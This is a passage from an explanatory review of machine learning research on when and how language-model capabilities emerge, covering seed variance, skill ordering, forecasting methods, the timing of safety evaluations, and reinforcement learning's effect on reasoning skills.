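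At many sizes, some runs learned to add the longer numbers and others mostly could not. As the models got wider or deeper, the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, apart from a jump between two and three layers, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size.

Chance can make it look as if there is a size threshold, and in a longer series it also affects where the threshold seems to be, as this invented example shows.

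| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| One possible series | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Another possible series | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success. The switch can come at any of the four steps between sizes, so two careful researchers could report different thresholds. In nearly all the remaining cases, the results go up and down. Using the same seed number for every size doesn't help, because a given seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

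The two groups also appeared in the loss on each answer's worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. The average loss over all tokens would have been less informative, because a long answer can be wrong in just one place.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict loss threshold. All the models trained until they could add numbers of the lengths in their training data, which did not include 40-digit numbers. The training loss is therefore no lower for a general method of addition than for one that works only up to 35 digits.

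Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the rule of moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front and the rule of moving whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer models, most got nearly every sentence right where the rules differ, but some got nearly every one wrong. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they applied neither rule consistently.

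### A substitute for training large models many times

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and the readout to random weights. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different reinitializations for each mixture.

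| Share of MMLU in the mixture | Results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs scored close to 0% |
| 10% | One group scored close to 0%, the other about 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All runs scored around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test found it very unlikely that the runs formed a single group. The overall training loss across 80 seeds, however, formed one smooth peak. Models can therefore differ sharply on a benchmark without a matching split in their overall loss.

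With the same 10% mixture, all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size. But the larger model made five passes over the data and the smaller one only two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training time. The number of runs for the larger model is also uncertain, because an appendix mentions 20 seeds per mixture instead of 80.

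More fundamentally, the method is a limited stand-in for full training runs because all runs of a given size shared the same pretrained layers. Those layers already contained most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so the experiment mainly shows whether a model relearns how to give a multiple-choice answer. Few runs recovered much of the original ability. Chance could matter more in full runs because every layer starts random, or less because training lasts far longer.

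### Skills that some networks never learn

Below a certain size, every addition run failed. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above it, so someone who trained just one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

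On a counting task, the models were trained to list the numbers between two given ones in sequences of up to 30, then tested on sequences of 60. One-layer models of every width were almost perfect at the trained lengths but failed on the longer sequences. Adding parameters helped only when they formed another layer. Similarly, widening an ordinary one-layer transformer does not give it induction heads, although in theory a one-layer network could make up for the missing layer if its width grew exponentially.

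Longer training seems unlikely to help either, since the one-layer models had already mastered the lengths they were trained on and had little left to gain from further updates. But the experiment shows only that they failed within 10,000 steps. The case that longer training wouldn't help is stronger for induction heads, because the obstacle is the network's design.

The counting task also produced an exception to the rule that larger models do better. As four-layer models got wider, their average accuracy first fell and then rose again. Successful runs kept improving with width. The average fell because, over part of that range, wider models were less likely to learn to count further than they had in training.

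### When longer training removes a skill

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that more training can take a skill away. This suggests that training time is not simply another route to the same state as scale. They gave transformers eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and asked for the label of a ninth image. At least one of the eight always showed the same kind of character as the ninth, so the model could copy its label from the prompt. Each kind of character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels instead.

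To see which method the model used, researchers tested it with new labels that changed from one prompt to the next. Only a model that reads the labels from the prompt can score above 50% on this test. Accuracy rose well above 50% and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas the longest new run lasted 50 million steps.

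Model size had a mixed effect. Adding layers made no consistent difference, and a model with 18 layers peaked lower than one with 12. Wider models reached a higher peak and lost the skill more slowly. A penalty on large weights seemed to keep models from losing the skill for as long as the experiments lasted, but models trained with it memorized hardly any labels. The models were all small, and none were language models, though they also gained and then lost the skill when the researchers replaced the images with token representations from LLaMA.

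*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer and examined what replaced the skill. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which it had memorized which label belongs to which character but could use this knowledge only if the right label also appeared in the prompt.

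Both strategies used the same heads in the second layer. Early on, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later they attended to their own position instead, and the second layer still copied labels but chose them differently. The researchers checked this by combining layers from different checkpoints. Once the second-layer heads had formed, replacing their weights with those from any later checkpoint, including the last, barely changed the network's behaviour.

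The shared heads also help explain why the network learns a skill that it later drops. When the data made memorization useless, the network got stuck on a long plateau. When the researchers supplied the second-layer and readout weights from an ordinary run, it quickly learned to use the prompt. Learning the hybrid strategy had evidently built something that in-context learning also depends on. This helped only within a certain period, though, and a network that had fully formed the hybrid strategy did not go on to learn the in-context one.

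Whether the hybrid strategy wins in the end seems to depend on how precise each method can become. In-context learning has to match two people's drawings of the same character, which are never identical, whereas a memorized label is always the same. When the researchers used the same image in the prompt and the question, in-context learning became as reliable as the hybrid strategy and did not fade in either the small network or one with 12 layers. Consistent with this, *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) argues from theory that in-context learning should fade when it ends up less accurate than memorization. In some of its experiments, in-context learning weakened but never disappeared.

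Language models trained on ordinary text can also lose a skill, and here size clearly matters. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested whether it would continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". Its accuracy fell from 94% at step 925 to nearly zero by step 3,500. It still continued "Tom cried because" with "he", so it had not lost the sentence pattern. A general preference for "he", which is more common in the data, had grown stronger than the rule that matches pronouns to names.

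The rule survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, which often support it, and in none of the runs on web text. Li and Sreedhar then scored public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Models of every size they tested learned the rule early. Those with at least 410 million parameters kept it, while the smaller ones later lost it, the smallest most completely. A researcher who compared only the finished models would conclude that the small ones could not learn the rule.

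A skill can also disappear for a while and return. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on prompts like the one about Mary and John, where it has to choose between the two names. Its accuracy fell below chance after step 1,000 and then recovered, while its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. These cases don't fit Du and colleagues' definition, which assumes that a skill, once present, stays present as the loss falls.

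### How much of the equivalence survives

More training cannot always make up for a smaller model. Some networks have too few layers to learn a skill, others cannot reach the loss it requires, and extra training can push a small model away from a rule that a larger one keeps.

A shared loss threshold remains a useful rule for broad benchmarks when the models have the same training data, tokenizer and architecture. It is least reliable for skills that training does not directly reward, such as adding longer numbers than the model has practised on. The claim about average speed is the safest of the three, partly because it is a weak claim. It is consistent with induction heads forming at the same time in models of every size, and with a large model with an unlucky seed learning later than a small one.

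In one version of the threshold idea, loss could determine how likely a model is to have a skill, whatever its size. This fits both Du and colleagues' curves and Zhao and colleagues' groups. To test it, researchers would need to train many seeds at several sizes and compare the share of successful runs at equal loss. Du and colleagues had the range of sizes and Zhao and colleagues had the seeds, but neither group made that comparison.

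## Can the order and timing of new skills be predicted?

Chance affects when a model gains a skill during training, and sometimes whether it gains the skill at all. Skills could still appear in a regular order, just as most children stand before they walk, although they start walking at different ages. If the order were regular, a developer would know which skill to expect next, but would need a separate forecast to know when, and existing forecasts cover only a few skills.

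### A similar order in different models

Liu and colleagues used their 91 small tasks to look for a regular order in which skills appear. Fifty-three are simple, such as capitalizing a letter or translating a word into French. The other 38 chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills appear in a stable order across models, and that models learn the parts of a task before the whole, even though nobody arranges the training text as lessons.

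Liu and colleagues recorded when each skill reached a pass mark of 80% in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over at most the first trillion tokens of training. For each pair of models, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the skills appear in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Those pairs include the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is in the table of correlations but not among the nine models described in the paper. Without it, the average across the remaining 36 pairs is 0.82.

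Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first. Switching between upper and lower case followed, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Most of the chained tasks came late or never.

Task rankings sometimes matched more closely between models of similar size than between models from the same family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Shared failures may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking, so two small models that fail the same hard tasks count as matching on them, although neither has shown when it would learn them. The ranking is also coarse at the start, because checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart and all the skills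 that a model gains in its first 20 billion tokens get the same date.

The chained tasks test the second half of the hypothesis. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the chained task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before only one part in 19 cases and before both in three. If the order were random and no two skills appeared at the same time, the chained task would come last in only a third of cases, so 71% is well above chance.

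However, two features of the test favour the expected order. A chained task counts as in order even if it appears at the same checkpoint as its parts. Chained tasks also score lower because the model has to get every step right. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time, so it passes the 80% threshold on each step but not on the chain. The chained task would then appear later even if learning the steps didn't help the model learn the chain.

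All three cases in which the chained task emerged before both of its parts involve giving a first letter. In Liu and colleagues' published examples, the separate first-letter task uses a whole sentence, while the chained versions use a single word. The skill tested separately may therefore differ somewhat from the one used in the chain.

### Why the pass mark matters

The agreement between models depends heavily on how researchers define the pass mark. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36 pairs of models, using several definitions.

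| A skill counts as present when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A relative mark is very low for a model that never becomes good at a task, so a few lucky guesses can meet it early. The task then moves to the front of that model's ranking but stays near the back of a stronger model's.

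Liu and colleagues suggest that models reach a fixed mark when the underlying computation starts to work, and that this happens in the same order across models. But the order also depends on how difficult the tasks are. If every model levels off at 85% on a task, models will tend to reach the 80% mark late, even if they learned most of the skill early. The consistent order is therefore good evidence about when models become competent at a task, but weaker evidence about when they start to learn it.

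### Filling in a missing learning curve

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a chained task would change over a training run without using the task's own scores. They gave the model prompts for each task, kept the ones it answered correctly, and averaged the model's internal activity at the point where the answer begins. This gave them a list of numbers representing each task. They held out one chained task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar representations.

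The predictions covered 26 chained tasks. The mean R² ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across models, where 1 is a perfect score. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, R² was 0.99 for translating from French and capitalizing the result, but only 0.51 for the same chain starting from English.

Here R² is the square of the correlation between the two curves, so it measures how well their shapes match but not their heights. If the real score rises from 0 to 80% and the prediction is always half the real score, R² is still 1. The average gap between the curves is the safer measure, and it ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the gap grew by 13.5 points on average, yet R² rose slightly for two of the nine models. Knowing how a model learned to capitalize and to translate was evidently not enough to predict how well it would do both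 together.

None of these predictions was made before training. The representation is calculated from prompts that the model already answers correctly, so the model must already have the skill. The method also uses the other tasks' scores from the same stretch of training. It could save testing by reconstructing a curve that nobody measured, but developers can't use it to anticipate a skill that no checkpoint has yet. The shared order is more useful for that, because developers can use the order in an earlier model to guess the order in the next one.

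### Phases of word prediction

Models also resemble one another in how they learn to predict ordinary words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints. They used Pythia and GPT-2 models, and trained three designs on the same text in the same order: a transformer; RWKV, a modern recurrent network; and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention.

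They compared the probability that each model gave to a word with three simple clues:

- how common the word is in general
- how often it follows the four words before it
- how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words

After "once upon a", for example, "the" is more common overall, but "time" is more likely given the preceding words. The researchers combined the three clues in a formula, fitted it to each checkpoint's predictions, and tracked each clue's weight through training.

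Every model went through the same phases. At first the weight on general frequency rose steeply, and when it peaked, the three clues accounted for 86–98% of the variation in the model's predictions. The weight on frequency then fell while the weight on the preceding four words rose. Finally the weights levelled off. Small models continued to rely more on frequency than large ones did.

The phases occurred at different points in training for different models. They generally came earlier in larger Pythia models, but later in the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes. Models trained on a collection of web pages reached them in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they processed only about a quarter as many tokens per step. Step and token counts were therefore both poor measures for comparing models' progress through the phases.

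Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may itself fix the order. That is plausible because every word in the training text provides evidence about how common words are, while any particular run of four words is rare. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found a similar progression in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made artificial versions of a Wikipedia dataset that preserved only the dependencies among a limited number of tokens at a time. They trained a small BERT-like model on the real text and measured its loss on these versions. Its loss on the simplest versions stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data, while its loss on the most complex version was still falling.

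These regularities concern averages over many words and are of little use for predicting when a model will learn to add or write working code. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

### Calculating a delay from the structure of the data

To calculate when a skill will appear, it helps to know what the network has to discover in the data. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, make this part of the definition. They call a capability emergent if, as training data, compute or model size increases:

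1. performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly
2. several tasks improve in this way at the same time
3. the network learns a structure in the data that the capability depends on, and progress on the capability follows the learning of that structure

This definition is much stricter than one that requires only a change from failing to passing. A model that suddenly learned only to finish one kind of list would not meet it. Induction heads fit the definition better, because many predictions improve when they form. The third condition also gives researchers something to measure in advance. Physicists use "order parameter" for a quantity that tracks the formation of a structure, such as the regular arrangement of molecules in a freezing liquid. For a language model, the order parameter might be the share of its sentences that are grammatical.

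The researchers tested the idea on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes, and rules for which properties each entity can have. For example, a man can walk and be tall, but a telephone cannot. They trained a small transformer on new sentences at every step. Most of the training was on writing sentences freely, and the rest was on unscrambling sentences or writing sentences around given words.

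The transformer learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and shortly afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and at using given words. Its accuracy at matching descriptions to entities stayed only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until roughly 10,000 steps, then eventually climbed to 30–35%. The researchers estimated that memorizing the pairs it had seen could have raised its accuracy to 20% at most, so the model must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

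Lubana and colleagues explain this last change with a graph. It has a dot for each entity and each property, and a line between two dots when they appear together in the training data. If the model has seen "tall lawyer", "tall man" and "the man walks", a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walks", but none leads to "telephone". The model can therefore infer that lawyers walk.

With only a few lines, the graph consists of many small clusters, and most valid pairs have no path between them. As lines accumulate at random, the clusters merge, and past a certain number a single cluster quickly takes in a large share of the dots. Mathematicians call this percolation. For E entities and K properties, the change comes at about

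number of lines ≈ √(E × K)

For the artificial language, this is about 4,000 lines. That number does not translate directly into training steps, because a network may need to see a pair several times before it learns from the pair. But if training adds lines at a steady rate, the delay should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the delay.

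The experiments matched this prediction. The researchers varied the number of properties and divided the training steps by the square root of that number. On this scale, descriptions began to improve at matching points. The model learned grammar and the rules for verbs at the same time as before, as expected, because the extra properties do not affect them.

Unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions did not follow the formula. Its delay grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties meant an eightfold delay. With twice as many entities, the power was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain this, which is a serious limitation because unscrambling is closer to what people would call a capability than the underlying rules are. Even for descriptions, the theory gives only a ratio between runs, so researchers have to measure one run before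 they can forecast another. The theory also requires a full account of the data's structure, which no one has for ordinary text.

### Finetuning as a preview

Another approach starts from models that cannot yet do a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues finetuned models, which means they took finished or partly trained models and trained them further on examples of one task. The finetuned models rose above chance at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, so finetuning made the skill visible in weaker models. With more finetuning examples, even weaker models rose above chance.

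The forecast extends this trend in the other direction:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that are all near chance on the task.
2. Finetune them on various numbers of examples, from the full set down to a few hundred.
3. Estimate the pre-training loss at which accuracy starts to rise for each number of examples.
4. Fit a curve to these losses and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

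The curve has the form

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the skill appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants that the researchers fit to the results. The method treats pre-training loss as a stand-in for both model size and training time, so it inherits the weaknesses of that idea.

The test used OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of the smallest model and checked the forecasts against the two larger ones. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the best checkpoints to see how early they could forecast a skill. For MMLU and GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, the forecast worked with checkpoints that had used about a quarter of the compute needed for the skill to appear. For a test of everyday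 knowledge and one of grammatical judgement, it needed checkpoints that had used about half.

A margin of 0.1 in loss can cover a wide range of model sizes. Snell and colleagues separately forecast that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model in the family. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, compared with that model's 70 billion. In this size range, a difference of 0.1 would correspond to nearly a tripling of model size. Loss falls faster with size for smaller models, so the same margin covers a narrower range. No one could check this forecast, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

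The researchers also made their predictions already knowing when the skills on the four benchmarks had appeared. They contrast their predictions, which reached four times ahead in compute, with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached about a thousand times ahead but covered tasks on which smaller models already did better than chance. It is also unknown why finetuning shifts the point of emergence. It may speed up the formation of a skill or only bring out one that is already there.

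### Warning signs within a single run

Newer work forecasts when an individual run will gain a skill. Forecasts based only on model size and data miss the variation between seeds that Baherwani and colleagues found. Aoyama and colleagues use training settings to predict when induction heads will form, but this also gives the same prediction for every seed. Those settings include the amount of repetition in the text. In one run, only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, and the heads did not form.

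Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead used an early sign inside the network. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so the formation of a previous-token head might signal that an induction head will follow. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, the attention of a first-layer head to the previous token crossed a set threshold before the skill appeared, typically 975 steps earlier. The runs that crossed the threshold earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

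A simple threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but gave only about 50 steps' notice because it was detecting the change as it happened. A forecast also has to come early enough to be useful, so a high correlation alone is a poor measure of its quality.

Unlike most studies of progress measures, Howe's included predictions made in advance. Before training new models, Howe set a rule that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule held in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. It failed when Howe changed the training speed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the alarm step, and a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times covered all five new runs at a learning rate Howe had not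 tried before.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Howe built a second kind of language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying, and removed the repetition so that learning to copy would not help the models. The alarm went off in all ten runs. When it also required a slight improvement in copying, there were no false alarms in these tests. A developer who wanted such a warning for another skill would need to know which internal parts the skill requires and what else those parts are useful for, and researchers rarely know either.

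The variation that Howe predicted was also small. The slowest run took 1.3 times as long as the fastest, so guessing about 6,500 steps for every run would always have been within 900 steps.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tried something similar with public language models. Dong's theory is that a circuit does almost nothing until its last parts come together by chance, and that the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of missing parts. Dong fitted a timing formula to five Pythia models, fixed its constants, and used it to estimate when induction appeared in six other models. The median error was 5%, although other reasonable definitions of that date gave errors of up to 13%. All five Pythia runs that Howe examined acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, so any forecast for Pythia should also be more accurate than simply guessing that number.

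Another of Dong's experiments shows why a forecast must account for future data. Dong added passages of repeated tokens to ordinary text partway through training. The models learned to copy in all ten runs above a certain concentration and in none of the 12 below it. The later Dong added the passages, the longer learning took, and when they were added after a certain point, the models never learned to copy. These differences were not visible in the loss on ordinary text, which fell smoothly throughout. A developer who changes the data mixture during a run can therefore bring a skill forward, delay it or prevent it, whatever the original forecast. Changes to the network can do the same, as the experiments that supplied the right attention pattern showed.

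### Testing a model that is still learning

If a skill can appear within a small fraction of a training run, a safety test result applies only to the checkpoint tested. Barez and colleagues conclude that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. For example, the test of made-up word endings would have shown no sign of the skill in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 1 trillion tokens, but a working skill at 4 trillion.

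Safety policies have nevertheless relied on tests at intervals. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute or stage of development. Developers largely choose these points themselves.

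Evidence on timing suggests that such intervals may be too long. For a model of fixed size, and without better algorithms, four times the compute means four times the tokens. In Pythia's case, a test at step 36,000 would be followed by the next at the very end of the run. Suppose a dangerous skill followed its warning sign as closely as induction did in Howe's experiments, with the sign at step t and the skill at step 1.19t. Tests at fourfold intervals would have about a one in eight chance of landing between the two. To be sure of detecting the sign before the skill appeared, a developer would need about eight tests in each fourfold interval. There is no particular reason to expect other skills to follow the same ratio, and for most of them nobody knows what the warning sign would be.

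Finetuning gives earlier warning of new skills. Its lead of two to four times in compute would cover much or all of a fourfold interval between tests, so finetuning a checkpoint on the dangerous task before testing it would make that interval less risky. It would also help reveal skills that the checkpoint has but does not show. However, Snell and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks with plenty of examples, and they warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent.

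A missed warning does more harm than a false alarm. Barez and colleagues describe this for an earlier problem, forecasting whether a model will memorize a particular piece of text. A missed warning there means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute. It makes sense to accept some false alarms for dangerous skills too, but an alarm that goes off in every run, as the simple one did in Howe's second language, gives the developer no information.

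Barez and colleagues describe a full system that would monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, intervene if it leaves a range set in advance, and then test again. They found no published system that does all of this at scale, and nearly all the early-warning signs they reviewed were found by analyzing finished runs. Howe's blind tests are an exception, but only for one skill in very small models.

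Until forecasts improve, evaluators can at least schedule tests based on when change is most likely, such as when developers lower the learning rate or switch to more carefully selected data late in training. A model that passed its tests just before either stage needs to be tested again afterwards.

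## Can reinforcement learning produce capabilities the pretrained model lacked?

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. The number of parameters stays the same, so a skill that appears at this stage emerges during training. It is harder to tell whether the skill is new or whether the pretrained model already had it but rarely used it.

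In mathematics and programming, a simple program can assign the reward: 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The checker gives each attempt its reward.
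3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training can therefore strengthen a skill only if the model already uses it occasionally.

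### How a rare skill can look absent

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 12% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 72% | Almost 100% |

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts looks incapable on an ordinary test, but will probably solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

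A model that solves more of a benchmark than another when each gets one attempt per problem (k = 1) can solve less of it when k is large. Suppose that a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while its trained version has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. At k = 1, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average and the pretrained model solves 2%. At k = 256, the pretrained model solves about 99% and the trained model solves 60%.

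### The case that training strengthens old solutions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

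Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the starting model solved each of 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. The starting model also assigned reasonably high probability to the trained model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make solutions the starting model could already produce more likely, but lose some others.

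Newer evidence supports much of this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the improvement, after subtracting the reverse cases. But all the starting models could already reason at length, and many had learned to do so from a stronger model's solutions, which may have left reinforcement learning less to add.

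A small number of token choices can account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. The pretrained model could evidently carry out most of each solution. However, using its own first choices at the same positions gave only 14.7%, so the training had added knowledge of which token to choose.

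The result may also depend on what the model learned just before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to pre-training checkpoints improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the checkpoints were first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved pass@1. However, 32 attempts is a low limit, since the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments often crossed only after more attempts than that.

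Studies of agents that search for information also disagree. *KARL* (2026) reports better results at every k, including on prompts the starting model had not solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes its results to the agent choosing more often among search strategies it already had.

### A puzzle language the model had never seen

A new skill is hard to detect on a benchmark that the starting model can already solve with enough attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems, some of which the starting model apparently could not solve at all.

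The main experiment adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the pre-training data. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape, and that colour determines the next step. Another adds a colour to the end. In the experiment's puzzles, the program had to accept tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

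There were 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, produced no full solution in 128 attempts per problem. Sun and colleagues then tried three ways of training it, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per step:

- **Reward for full solutions only.** Training stalled, because the attempts all failed and gave the model nothing to learn from.
- **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This share improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with hardly any full solutions.
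- **Partial credit first, then full solutions only.** After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. It then shot up to nearly 100%, and the trained model also solved the test problems.

The model wrote 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 over those 450 steps. Even a 0.1% success rate would have produced about 350 full solutions, so the model could have had many successes to learn from while its success rate looked flat on a chart.

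Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it is closer to abrupt learning than to grokking in the original sense, because the model was also failing its training problems before the jump. They saw a similar jump in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family.

Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. It slightly raised the share of test cases passed, but the model never found a full solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely enough related to the target puzzles. The model mastered the target puzzles after practising on puzzles about matching patterns, but not after practising on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits.

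### Which skills transferred

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating shapes. They trained the model on 1,000 examples of each of six kinds of basic problem. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The starting model could already solve some basic problems, so they didn't need to give partial credit.

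| Test after training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New basic problems of the same kinds | 70–85% |
| Easy problems, one level above basic | 50–75% |
| Medium problems | 15–50% |
| Hard problems | Below 10% |
| Unseen combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
| Special cases that need a different approach | Near zero |

One of the combinations was a moving container with gravity. Before training, the model almost never solved such problems. The special cases included balls that repeat the same path forever, which a program can handle by using the setup's symmetry.

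The models' success at combining skills contrasts with the results of *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics study by some of the same researchers, in which models that had learned two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a program can join separate modules, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea to connect the parts. Neither study found much success with new kinds of solution.

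### Why the reward can jump

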